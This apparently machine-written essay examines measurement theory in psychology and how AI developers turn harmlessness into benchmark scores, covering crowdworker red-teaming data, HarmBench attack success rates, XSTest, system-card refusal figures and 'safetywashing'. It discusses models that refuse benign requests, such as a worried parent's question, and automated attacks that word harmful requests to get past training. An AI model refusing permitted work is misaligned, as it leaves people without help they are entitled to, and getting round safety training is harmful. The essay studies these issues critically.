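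Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, calls this a pathology, meaning that a discipline accepts its central hypothesis without seriously testing it and does not notice that it has done so. He thinks psychologists wanted the prestige of physics and, later, the research grants that came with looking rigorous.

Some psychologists answered that they do test the hypothesis, through item response models. In the simplest of these, a person of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

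$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance, and someone one unit above it has a 73 per cent chance. The formula subtracts a difficulty from an ability, so it treats both as quantities. If real answers fit the formula, that might seem to be evidence that ability and difficulty are quantities.

Michell replies that test makers usually throw out the questions that don't fit. With enough effort, he says, they could assemble questions to fit any model, including one by Louis Guttman in which a person gets a question right exactly when her ability is at least as great as its difficulty. Guttman's model requires only that abilities and difficulties can be put in order. A good fit is therefore weak evidence about the attribute if test makers got it by discarding the questions that didn't fit.

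Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh defended item response models by arguing that nobody can test one assumption of a model in isolation. Cronbach and Meehl had faced the same difficulty in interpreting a failed prediction. Michell replied in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004) that he was criticizing psychometricians, not their models, and that what an experiment tests depends on what the experimenter already accepts. He is right that a researcher with good independent reasons for her other assumptions could test the disputed one. Few psychologists have such reasons, which strengthens his opponents' argument but does little to justify their confidence in their scores.

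*What are we really measuring?* says that psychologists have "largely ignored rather than refuted" Michell's critique. Ignoring it often does no harm. A college that wants its 50 strongest applicants needs only to rank them. Flynn's main finding also holds whether or not intelligence is a quantity, because the share of Dutchmen who solved more than 24 puzzles still rose from 31 to 82 per cent. The critique casts doubt only on the conversion of that rise into 21 IQ points.

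### Requiring the attribute to exist

Michell holds that psychologists should not call something measurement until they have shown that there is a quantity to measure. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) require only that, for a test to be valid, the attribute exist and variations in it cause the results to vary. The Stanford AIMS Lab reports this definition of validity.

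They were rejecting the network of laws that Cronbach and Meehl had proposed. In his dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (2003), Borsboom imagines a theory on which intelligent people know more and commit fewer crimes, and an IQ test whose scores correlate at 0.5 with a test of general knowledge and at −0.4 with months spent in prison. These results match the theory, and on Borsboom's reading of Cronbach and Meehl, validity consists in this match. But a record of how many years each person spent at school might well produce the same two correlations. Cronbach and Meehl would reply that the psychologist needs more predictions, including some that tell intelligence apart from schooling. Borsboom could agree that she should make them, but he distinguishes evidence that the test measures intelligence from the fact that it does. He calls the search for such evidence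 "validation" and uses "validity" for what the search is meant to establish.

Borsboom also cannot see how a test could measure people's attitude to nuclear energy if attitudes do not exist. He admits that saying an attribute exists is one of the more serious claims a scientist can make, and that it is hard to prove or refute.

Realists require that an attribute exist before the test that measures it. People sometimes complain that operational definitions impose this requirement, but a strict operationalist gets her concept by choosing a test and needs no attribute behind it. Realists therefore allow for the discovery that a test measures nothing, which strict operationalism rules out. They don't have to know in advance what the attribute is like. Flynn's tests could have been measuring habits of abstract thought for decades while everybody who used them believed they were measuring something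 else.

The definition of validity is too broad. A bad night's sleep lowers people's scores on an IQ test. Since sleep exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores, the definition makes an IQ test valid for measuring sleep. Borsboom separates whether a test measures an attribute from how well it does so, and could say that an IQ test measures sleep very badly. But then a test would be valid for measuring nearly anything that affects people's answers. To be useful, the definition needs an account of how the attribute leads people to the answers they give.

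### Questionnaires about nothing

In 2017 Andrew Maul, who studies educational measurement, applied the usual checks to questionnaires he had designed to measure nothing. He started with a scale by the psychologist Carol Dweck about whether people believe they can change their intelligence. He replaced "intelligence" with "gavagai", a word the philosopher W. V. Quine had invented for a thought experiment about translation. Respondents rated their agreement with statements such as "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are". Maul told them to go with their gut and not to look up unfamiliar words.

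Psychologists usually run three checks on a questionnaire. Cronbach's alpha tells them how closely the answers hang together. For $k$ items whose answers correlate with one another at $\bar r$ on average, and vary about equally, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

The second check, factor analysis, looks for latent dimensions, which are unobserved ways people might differ that would explain why their answers correlate. The third compares the total score with other measures. Borsboom (2006) complained that this routine had hardly changed since the 1950s. The routine also matters outside universities because, as *Measuring Well What Is Ill Defined* (2024) points out, people use it to justify questionnaires that hold schools to account.

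Maul's questionnaires passed. Arias and colleagues (2020), in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, summarise his three studies:

| What respondents rated | Alpha | Share of common variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about "gavagai" (400 people) | 0.91 | 99%, by two related dimensions |
| Scrambled Latin used as filler by printers | 0.96 | 92%, by one dimension |
| No statement at all, only an item number | 0.96 | 98%, by one dimension |

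With eight items, an alpha of 0.96 means that the average correlation between two items is about 0.75. Scores for gavagai also correlated at 0.41 with Dweck's original scale, and at 0.09 with both agreeableness and openness to experience. A correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than one per cent of the variation, but it was statistically significant, and a researcher who believed in gavagai could have reported it as support. Maul concluded that psychologists should treat good results on these checks as "a default expectation for survey response data" rather than as evidence that a questionnaire measures anything.

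Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017), in *How to Measure Nothing*, doubted that Maul had measured nothing. Each respondent might have mentally replaced "gavagai" with a trait of her own choosing and answered consistently about that. They added that Maul's items were nearly interchangeable, so anyone who answered one in a certain way had good reason to answer the rest the same way. They would have been more alarmed if items with very different meanings had passed the same tests.

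Arias and colleagues tested both ideas. They gave the gavagai questionnaire to 610 people and then asked each person what, if anything, they had taken the word to mean. Four in five had given it a meaning.

| Meaning given to "gavagai" | People | Alpha | Correlation with Dweck's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 77 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Personality | 109 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Something else | 310 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
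| Nothing | 114 | 0.55 | 0.21 |

For the first group, the questionnaire was Dweck's scale under another name. The people who gave the word no meaning gave much less orderly answers. One reported having "responded all yes", even though half of the statements contradict the other half. The overall alpha of 0.92 had concealed a mixture of different attributes and, for some people, none. The researchers discovered this by asking one open question, which is not part of the usual checks.

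This explanation cannot cover questionnaires with no intelligible words. For a second study, Arias and colleagues asked 548 people how accurately seven invented adjectives, such as "cethonit" and "ormourse", described them. Alpha was 0.89, and a model with a single dimension fitted the answers almost perfectly, better than it fitted the same people's answers to a real extraversion scale. But a model that sorts people into types fitted the answers to the invented adjectives better still. Some people kept to the middle of the scale, some kept rejecting the adjectives, and others answered more or less at random.

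Distinct types of respondent can pass for a dimension. If half of the respondents tick 1 for every item and the other half tick 3, every pair of items correlates perfectly. Factor analysis works from the correlations, so it produces one strong dimension. Someone who expected a trait would take this as confirmation, even though the respondents differed only in how they filled in a form.

The checks still have some value. The same 548 people also answered seven ordinary questions that another researcher had chosen because they were unrelated, and factor analysis found no common dimension among them. Factor analysis can therefore expose a questionnaire whose items do not belong together, but it cannot explain why other items do. The gavagai studies are strong evidence that psychologists should find out why before they name a trait. Rhemtulla and colleagues recommend observing behaviour as well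 as asking questions. This is the same remedy as Campbell and Fiske's, since a habit of ticking the middle box would not affect how people behave outside the questionnaire.

Maul partly blames operationalist habits, which let psychologists avoid saying what an attribute is apart from the test. But a strict operationalist would not have claimed that the invented adjectives revealed a trait behind the answers. To make that mistake, a psychologist has to believe in the trait, as a realist does, while relying on evidence about the answers alone.

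### Defining a concept by a test for now

In 2021 the philosopher Elina Vessonen defended what she calls local operationalism, the view that scientists may define some concepts by a test. A local operationalist might define well-being as the score on a certain questionnaire without defining temperature by a test. Vessonen thinks psychologists quite often slip from claims about test scores to claims about something beyond the test. She wants them to say openly that they are defining their concepts by tests until they can justify claiming more.

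Vessonen imagines an early twentieth-century researcher who has made a test from puzzles, vocabulary questions and memory tasks. The researcher doesn't know whether people do well because of one general skill, a cluster of skills or practice at taking tests, and so says that, for now, intelligence is what the test tests. Vessonen recommends attaching the name of the test to every result. A study would report, for example, that people with higher incomes had more well-being as measured by questionnaire Q. Under this policy, psychologists could have reported the higher puzzle scores in Flynn's data without claiming that people had become far more intelligent.

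Vessonen answers four common objections. One is Hempel's worry that concepts will multiply without end. She replies that scientists will drop the concepts that prove useless and can connect those they keep. Psychiatrists, for example, have worked out which score on one depression scale corresponds to recovery on another, although one gives more weight to bodily symptoms. Such conversions hold only on average. A patient who feels cheerful but still cannot sleep or eat might count as recovered on one scale and not the other, so a doctor would need to know which scale a study had used.

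She answers the charge of antirealism by saying that researchers do not deny that something lies behind the scores, but decline to describe it because they do not yet know enough. This seems right, and it makes her position very different from strict operationalism, which leaves nothing behind the scores to discover.

Maul and Joshua McGrane had objected that if reality does not constrain a concept, researchers can define it however they like. Someone who wanted well-being to rise with income could keep rewriting her questionnaire until it did. Vessonen replies that a concept has to stay close to the ordinary meaning of its name and prove useful in finding regularities, and that colleagues will reject one that does neither. The requirement about regularities is a strong part of this reply, because researchers cannot make a concept yield regularities just by wanting it to. But the reply also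 relies on colleagues being critical, and Michell's 39 textbooks suggest that a whole profession can settle on a definition because it is convenient.

The remaining objection, from Gillies, is that someone who defines a concept by a test can't call the test inaccurate. Vessonen accepts this, but says a researcher can still check precision, meaning whether repeated measurements agree, and can ask about accuracy once she is ready to propose what lies behind the scores. If she suspects that people answer a well-being questionnaire by judging their lives as a whole, she can have them think aloud as they fill it in. Precision alone is little protection against a bad test, since Maul's respondents gave very consistent answers to items with no content. Vessonen's defence therefore depends on researchers eventually moving beyond the definition they adopted "for now", which she says can take decades.

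### How psychologists found implicit memory

Uljana Feest gives operational definitions a more active part in research. In a 2005 article, she argued that Stevens, like Tolman, was specifying, partially and provisionally, what he would count as a sign of the thing he wanted to study. According to the New Books Network's summary of her book *Operationism in Psychology* (2025), she presents this as a way to make progress when researchers do not know what their target is like, or even whether it exists.

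Her best example is how psychologists came to divide memory. They had long tested it mainly by showing people a list of words and later asking them to recall the words or pick them out from among others. People with amnesia do very badly at both. From the late 1960s, Elizabeth Warrington and Lawrence Weiskrantz gave amnesic patients different tasks, such as identifying a word from fragments of its letters. The patients did much better with words they had seen before, even when they could not remember seeing them.

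In 1984 Peter Graf, Larry Squire and George Mandler published an experiment that shows how much a result can depend on the exact operation. They showed people a list of words and later gave them the first three letters of each word, for example MAR for MARKET. When asked to use the letters as a clue for recalling the list, patients with amnesia did worse than others. When asked instead to write down the first word that the same letters brought to mind, the patients produced as many words from the list as anybody else.

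The second version is a priming test. To score it, a psychologist has to allow for people who would have written MARKET anyway. Suppose 50 per cent of those who saw the list complete the letters with the listed word, as do 10 per cent of those who never saw it. The difference of 40 percentage points is the effect of having seen the list. Healthy people show such effects too. In a 1982 study by Endel Tulving, Daniel Schacter and Heather Stark, people were much worse at recognising words after a week than after an hour, but having seen the words still helped them complete fragments almost as much.

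A strict operationalist could have recorded all of this and given priming a separate name, as she could have done with Rayleigh's two gases. Graf and Schacter instead called it "implicit memory" in 1985, which implied that the recall tests had missed part of what they were supposed to detect. That claim relied on a wider idea of memory, roughly that a past experience still makes a difference, and psychologists did not get that idea from the recall tests.

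Psychologists also needed a settled test of recall to show that the patients failed at it, and the second instruction to show what the patients had kept. Dividing the concept gave psychologists a new provisional definition, the effect of an earlier experience on someone who is not trying to remember it, which they could use to look for further differences. They still disagree about whether priming and recall depend on separate brain systems or on different uses of one system, and priming may itself turn out to be several things.

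This is the strongest case so far of people using operational definitions to find a property that was not part of their original concept. The discovery depended on someone trying a task that she had no reason to try under the accepted definition of memory.

### Disagreements about measurement and about a word

Some of the dispute over operationalism is about what the word means. Michell uses it for the habit of calling any rule for assigning numbers a measurement. Vessonen uses it for a cautious way of reporting results, and Feest for a way of exploring. A psychologist could condemn the first and practise the other two without contradiction. Michell himself writes that psychometricians would no longer be doing pathological science if they openly said that they were only assuming their attributes to be quantities, and that somebody would have to investigate this later. Vessonen asks for much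 the same openness.

Borsboom and Feest also disagree less than they seem to. Borsboom says what must be true for a test to measure something, while Feest describes what researchers can do before they know whether it is true. By Borsboom's definition, the recall tests may have been measuring one kind of memory all along, even while psychologists were still working out, in the way Feest describes, that there was more than one kind.

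Vessonen and Feest do differ over what a researcher can say in the meantime. Vessonen's researcher, who defines memory by recall, can report that the patients have no memory as measured by recall, but she has to change her definition before she can say that the test missed anything. Feest's researcher can suspect from the start that the test missed something, because she took recall only as a sign of memory. Vessonen's rule is safer for announcing a result to the public, but Feest's approach is better for making discoveries, since a researcher who suspects that a test has missed something has a reason to try another one.

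The deepest disagreement is over whether psychologists must show that an attribute is a quantity before they devise ways to measure it, as Michell wants. The history of temperature counts against such a rule. People built and compared thermometers for more than two centuries before William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed in 1848 a scale that did not depend on any particular substance, and they learned much of what they knew about temperature from those imperfect instruments. Vessonen and Feest can fairly claim that psychologists should be free to work in the same way. But Michell complains that most psychologists stopped asking what their measurements mean, whereas physicists kept investigating whether their thermometers agreed and what the readings meant.

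## Harmlessness becomes a test score, 2021 to 2026

AI developers began measuring harmlessness without first finding out whether it is a quantity. They wanted to train models to behave well, and training requires numbers. In December 2021, Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic called an AI model "aligned" if it is helpful, honest and harmless, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Many developers would later try to measure these three qualities.

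In their short notes on "harmless", they wrote that a model should not be offensive or discriminatory. It should politely refuse to help with dangerous acts, such as building a bomb, and ideally recognize disguised requests for such help. It should also take care when its advice could have serious consequences. They added that what counts as harmful varies between people and cultures, and depends on who is asking, when and where. They saw an advantage in defining alignment so broadly, because it encourages testers to try many kinds of challenge.

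In an appendix, Askell and colleagues pointed out that if failing to help someone counts as harming them, helpfulness and harmlessness become the same thing. They kept both terms because it is easier in practice to tell active harm from a withheld benefit. This was sensible, but it lets a model that refuses every request count as perfectly harmless.

### Crowdworkers decide what harm is

Four months later, another Anthropic paper with many of the same authors turned the word into an operation. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, hired people online to talk to a model. For harmlessness, the procedure went like this:

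1. A worker tries to get the model to do something harmful, such as help her plan a bank robbery.
2. At each turn the model offers two replies. She picks the more harmful one, and the conversation continues from there.
3. The researchers treat the reply she passed over as the more harmless of the two.
4. They train a second model, called a preference model, to predict such choices by giving every reply a score.
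5. They train the assistant to write replies that get high scores.

If two replies score $s_1$ and $s_2$, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}}$$

The simplest item response model uses the same curve, with a person and a question in place of the two replies. Adding ten to every score would change nothing, so the scores can rank replies from more to less harmful but do not indicate where harmlessness begins.

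The workers' instructions, headed "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things", told them to get the model to say obnoxious, offensive and harmful things. Bai and colleagues wanted to test a training technique rather than define harm, so the instructions gave no definition and workers mostly decided for themselves. Partway through the project, the researchers sent their regular workers a list of further ideas. One was to ask the model how it got so good at sword fighting, to see whether it would play along. Another was to count factual mistakes about important matters as harmful. Workers who followed that advice were also judging honesty, so "harmful" meant something different in later conversations than in earlier ones.

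The workers were also much alike, and most lived in the United States. Of the 115 in the larger group, who mainly did the harmful conversations, 94 described themselves as white and none was under 25. Askell and colleagues had said that ideas of harm differ across cultures, but this operation could record only a narrow range of those ideas.

Bai and colleagues made their own choices on about 320 pairs of replies, drawn from both the helpful and the harmful conversations, and agreed with the workers 63 per cent of the time. Random choices would agree 50 per cent of the time, so this was only about a quarter of the way from chance to full agreement. They called the agreement poor, though they suspected that the sample was unrepresentative.

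Although the operation was loose, it showed that the two aims conflicted. Preference models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the more harmless reply, as did those trained mainly on harmlessness at picking the more helpful one. The set-up explains much of this, since the most helpful reply to a bank robber is usually also the most harmful. But the researchers had also told workers in the helpful conversations that the model should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests, and they had to train the models to see how strongly the two aims conflicted.

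### What auditors found in the data

Anthropic published the workers' choices, and other developers used them to train more than 200 models. For *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues read 4,200 of the roughly 42,000 replies that the workers had chosen as the more harmless of a pair.

| What the "more harmless" reply did | Share |
|---|---|
| Refused for safety reasons, or explained why the subject was harmful | 11.8% |
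| Failed to work, for example by writing nonsense or not understanding | 44.5% |
| Answered the harmful request or expressed a harmful opinion | 43.7% |

The workers had followed the instructions. Even if both replies explain how to steal a car, one is still worse. The mistake came later, when "less harmful than the other reply" was taken to mean "harmless". The auditors marked the replies themselves, one person per reply, so the percentages are approximate.

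*SEAL* (2024), another audit, finds far less harm. It covers all 160,800 pairs in the published training data, including the helpful conversations, and rates 94 per cent of the preferred replies and 90 per cent of the rejected ones as harmless. The two audits are hard to reconcile. About 27 per cent of the pairs came from the harmful conversations, so if 43.7 per cent of the preferred replies there were harmful, at least 12 per cent of all the preferred replies must have been. *SEAL* puts the figure at 6 per cent. The most likely explanation is that the auditors, too, meant different things by "harmless".

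Refusals made up 4.8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected replies in *SEAL*. Workers may still have cared about refusals, favouring them in the harmful conversations and disliking them in the helpful ones, so that the two preferences cancelled out.

Chehbouni and colleagues also trained three older models on the data, chosen because they had had little safety training. GPT-2 trained only on the helpful conversations refused about 0.1 per cent of unsafe requests. When trained on all of the data, it refused 61 per cent of them, but also 34 per cent of safe requests. The word "sorry" appeared in 20 per cent of its replies, up from 0.1 per cent. Some of these replies apologised for not understanding, which the model probably learned from confused replies labelled as harmless.

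### Refusals, attacks and false alarms

The simplest way to score harmlessness is the refusal rate from the example at the start. Chehbouni and colleagues counted refusals by having a computer search for phrases such as "I'm sorry". The method takes little work and anyone can repeat it, but it cannot distinguish a refusal from a misunderstanding. Bai and colleagues published their own model's reply to the question "How do we get rid of homeless people?" The model replied that it was sorry and did not understand the question, and it asked the user to clarify. A search for "I'm sorry" would count this reply as a refusal.

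HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, measures the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts to get harmful behaviour from a model that work. A low rate is good. A tester starts with a list of harmful behaviours and uses an automated attack to word each request so that it might get past the model's training. Another AI model then judges whether the reply actually does the harmful thing. This corrects one fault of counting apologies, because a reply that says sorry and then gives the instructions counts as a success for the attacker.

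The two measures can also disagree completely. Suppose a model answers everything with a row of punctuation marks. It seems as harmful as possible by refusal rate, because it never refuses, but perfectly harmless by attack success rate, because no attack on it succeeds. Nearly half of the "more harmless" replies in Anthropic's data were failures of this general kind.

The choice of behaviours matters as much as the judging. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, who tested statistically whether HarmBench measures one property, list the subjects of 398 of its requests:

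| Subject | Requests |
|---|---|
| Reproducing copyrighted text | 100 |
| Cybercrime | 67 |
| Misinformation | 65 |
| Other illegal activities | 63 |
| Chemical or biological harm | 56 |
| Harassment | 25 |
| General harm | 22 |

If each request counts equally, a model that recites every song and book it is asked for but refuses everything else scores 75 per cent. A model that helps with every chemical or biological request but refuses everything else scores 86 per cent, though few people would call it more harmless. It scores higher because the designers wrote fewer chemical and biological requests than requests for songs and books, and they may never have meant those numbers to reflect how bad each kind of harm is.

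XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, tests for the opposite mistake, refusing safe requests. It contains safe requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a computer process, and similar requests that are unsafe. The tester reports how often the model refuses each kind. A model can no longer get a good result by refusing everything, and a high refusal rate on the safe requests shows that it reacts to words instead of what the user wants.

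HELM Safety averages scores across several datasets. Two AI models mark each reply on a five-point scale, and the average of their marks is that reply's score. According to Stewart and colleagues, four of the five datasets go into a score for harmfulness: HarmBench, two other collections of harmful requests and the unsafe half of XSTest. The fifth tests for social bias. A model that refused every request would get full marks on all four, because the safe half of XSTest, which would reveal the needless refusals, does not count towards the harmfulness score.

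### What Anthropic reported in 2026

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a long document that describes how they tested it. Anthropic's cards report two main figures under "Safeguards and harmlessness". The harmless response rate is the share of harmful requests to which the model gives a harmless reply. The over-refusal rate is the share of benign requests that it refuses. Much like XSTest, the two figures cover both harmful replies and unnecessary refusals.

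Both figures soon became very good. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on one of these cards, reports a harmless response rate of 99.78 per cent and calls the test saturated, meaning that models score so close to the top that it hardly distinguishes them. The commentary treats refusals of benign requests as "the real test" instead. Opus 4.5 refused 0.23 per cent of these requests, while an earlier model, Sonnet 4.5, refused 0.05 per cent. Anthropic said in its *System Card* (2026) for its next large model, Claude Opus 4.6, that it had added harder tests.

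Anthropic also changed the categories it averaged. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview came out in April. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of its appendix, the model's harmless response rate was 97.84 per cent, 1.4 points lower than Opus 4.6's. Anthropic had added a category for illegal drugs, divided the one covering self-harm and eating disorders, and merged two about the sexual abuse of children. Such changes can move the average even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model scores 99 per cent in each of nine equally weighted categories, and the developer adds a tenth in which it scores 89 per cent. Its average falls to 98. The developer can avoid a false comparison by running the older model on the new categories too, but a reader who compares figures from two cards may not notice that the categories differ.

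Later cards make it less clear whether harmlessness belongs to the model or to the product built around it. In June, Anthropic reported that its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, had got worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It said it had largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, the standing instructions the model receives on the company's own website. A customer who builds a product on the same model without those instructions might therefore get less harmless replies. The September card for Fable 5.1 describes separate programs called classifiers, which block dangerous uses. Anthropic said these would continue to block some benign requests out of caution. The classifiers could therefore block a request that the model would have answered, and a test of the model alone would miss this.

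Evaluations now also cover whole conversations as well as single replies. In the card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic used conversations with several turns and credited the model with raising concerns about a user's aims earlier than previous models had. A refusal rate would not detect this improvement, because two models could refuse in the same number of conversations and still differ in how early they raise concerns.

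### Two models and ten requests

Suppose a tester writes six harmful requests and four safe ones, and reads every reply herself, so there is no doubt about what each model did. Model A refuses all ten. Model B refuses five of the harmful requests and answers everything else.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Safe requests refused | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
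| Requests handled correctly | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

A wins on refusing harmful requests and B wins on handling requests correctly. The second result depends on how many requests of each kind the tester wrote. With $h$ harmful requests and $s$ safe ones, and the same behaviour from both models, A handles $h$ correctly and B handles $\frac{5}{6}h+s$. So A leads on both scores if

$$h > 6s$$

With 72 harmful requests and 10 safe ones, A would handle 72 correctly and B would handle 70. The models would not have changed, but the tester could now report that A was better in every respect except that it refused safe requests.

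Counting correct replies also treats every mistake as equally bad. If answering the harmful request does damage $c$, and each wrongful refusal does damage $w$, then A does less damage whenever $c$ is more than $4w$. If B explained how to make a nerve agent, A is clearly the less harmful model. But if B only wrote a cruel limerick about somebody's boss, while A refused to tell a parent what to do about a child who had swallowed some pills, B is less harmful. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed distinguish between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for where they draw the lines.

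A strict operationalist would say that the two scores define two properties, that A has more of one and B has more of the other, and that there is nothing further to ask. She is right that "Which is more harmless?" is incomplete, just as asking whether a tall, thin man is bigger than a short, heavy one is incomplete until we know whether "bigger" means height or weight. Once we know, the answer doesn't depend on which tape measure or scales we use. Similarly, someone could ask which model would lead to fewer people being injured if a million people used it for a year. That question has an answer that neither score defines, and the ten replies are weak evidence about it.

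People who disagree about A and B may therefore agree about every reply. They may disagree about whether withholding help is a harm, which Askell and colleagues settled by using two words, or about how many refusals are as bad as one dangerous answer. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe the same confusion in debates about whether computer systems are fair. People who seemed to be arguing over formulas were arguing about values, because they had different ideas of fairness. Jacobs and Wallach want such arguments to happen openly, because the people most affected by a system can rarely take part in an argument about mathematics. The ratio of $h$ to $s$ is a small example, since it looks like a technical detail of the test but can decide which model wins.

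### Where the meaning goes

Wallach and colleagues' four stages help to locate what each score leaves out. The designers all start from the same background concept, but each score's systematised concept, or explicit formulation, is already different, and the designers did not always write it down.

| Measurement | Systematised concept, stated or implied | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score | Less bad than another reply | Workers' choices and a model that predicts them |
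| Refusal rate | Declines harmful requests | Requests and a list of phrases |
| Attack success rate | Does not do listed things, even under attack | Attacks and a judging model |
| XSTest's two rates | Refuses unsafe requests but not safe ones | Requests that sound alike |
| HELM Safety's average | Does well across several tests | Five datasets and two judging models |
| Anthropic's two rates | Gives harmless replies without refusing benign requests | The company's own sets of requests |

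The largest loss usually comes when somebody settles on a formulation. Model A's perfect score comes from deciding that refusing a worried parent is not a harm. Some loss is unavoidable because nobody can measure everything a word means, but people can object to a formulation they can read. Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often skip this step and go straight from the word to the instrument. Their example is two well-known stereotype benchmarks, whose makers left crowdworkers to decide whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. Bai and colleagues skipped the step deliberately, so each worker used her own idea of harm and the data contain only her choices.

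Meaning can also be lost when building the instrument. Someone might sensibly define harmlessness as refusing harmful requests, then search replies for "I'm sorry", which captures only part of that definition. She can fix this with a better search or a human reader, without changing her definition. Better marking would not help with model A, because the tester had already marked every reply correctly.

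The tester loses more information when she combines the marks. If she reports only that model B scored 9 out of 10, a reader cannot tell whether its mistake involved a limerick or a nerve agent. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks they examined rely mainly or entirely on pass or failure rates. Unlike the damage from a bad formulation, this loss is easy to undo if the tester keeps and publishes the replies.

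### Whether narrow definitions are worth having

The best argument for a narrow definition is that people can use it to find out where it fails. Chehbouni and colleagues took 50 requests about discrimination from XSTest and rewrote each with 50 different words for groups of people, making 2,500 requests. They counted apologies, as crudely as before. The version of GPT-2 trained on all of Anthropic's data refused 92 per cent of safe requests that mentioned African Americans, but only 20 per cent of those that mentioned older people. Although the definition of a refusal includes nothing about race or age, they could find this relation because the count was easy enough to repeat tens of thousands of times and meant the same thing each time. A panel that discussed how harmless each reply felt would have taken far longer and might have argued about every case.

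Explicit definitions also make omissions easier to notice. Wallach and colleagues show how one might define demeaning text as a list of patterns, such as comparing a group of people to animals or to a disease. A disabled reader could point out that the list doesn't include calling disabled people "inspirational". This gap would be much harder to find in a single score or in the unrecorded opinions of a hundred crowdworkers.

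But a critic usually needs a second measure, or at least a wider idea of the property. Jacobs and Wallach describe American health programmes that selected the patients with the greatest need for extra care, and measured need by predicted cost. Black patients often have less access to care, so less money is spent on them than on other patients who are equally ill. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the problem by comparing predicted costs with records of the patients' health. Defining need as predicted cost gave them a precise figure to check, but the idea of checking it against health had to come from outside that definition.

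The case against narrow definitions is mostly about what happens after people get used to them. *The Benchmark Trap* gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that scores insulting and hateful text with a program called Perspective. Researchers came to accept Perspective's scores as the standard for toxicity, despite its known biases. Its owner will soon shut it down, after which nobody will be able to repeat the operation. HELM Safety has a similar weakness, since one of its judges is the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. If its owner withdraws that version, testers will need another judge. Bridgman would have told them to give the new scores a new name until they had checked that both judges agree.

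People can also mistake a fault in one instrument for a fact about the world. Of 100 influential papers that cite Bai and colleagues, Chehbouni and colleagues found that about half present a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness as a consequence of making models safe. But Bai and colleagues had partly blamed their own method. Workers steered the helpful conversations towards the better reply and the harmful ones towards the worse reply, and the researchers believed that this difference made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless. They had also found that larger models were better at being both at once. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had a high harmless response rate and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Some conflict will always remain, because helping someone rob a bank does harm. But much of the trade-off that researchers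 measured in 2022 probably came from the data and models of that year.

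## Checking whether safety scores stand for one property, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, researchers have been checking whether a safety score, such as a harmless response rate of 99 per cent, measures a single property that some models have more of than others. They have mostly used methods that psychologists developed for testing people.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

A safety score may rise simply because models are getting better at everything. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested for this in three steps:

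1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as school mathematics and medical exam questions.
2. They found the weighted sum of these scores on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, and they used it as a measure of general ability.
3. They ranked the models by this measure and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

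For comparison, the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams correlate at about 0.82, and the average correlation among the tests of knowledge and reasoning was 0.68. In the table, a higher score on a safety benchmark always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
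| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| HarmBench, under three kinds of attack | Resists attempts to get harmful replies | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for making weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

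Ren and colleagues examined safety benchmarks and concluded that scores on around half of them closely follow a model's general ability. A developer could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

A high correlation does not prove that two scores measure the same thing. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies rise together because both increase with age. Similarly, the developers with the most computing power may also do the most safety training, so a real safety property could rise with ability too. But a developer who cites a better ETHICS score as evidence of safety should at least show that the score improved more than the model's general ability would predict.

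WMDP is a knowledge test scored in reverse, so models score higher when they answer fewer questions correctly. Ren and colleagues rightly point out that a developer can't raise this score by making a model more capable, and they therefore consider WMDP unsuitable for safetywashing. But the score's correlation with general ability is −0.88, which is a stronger relationship than a correlation of 0.82.

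Their clearest example concerns calibration, meaning whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. In a simplified version, a model that is right with frequency $p$ and always states confidence $c$ scores

$$(p-c)^2 + p(1-p)$$

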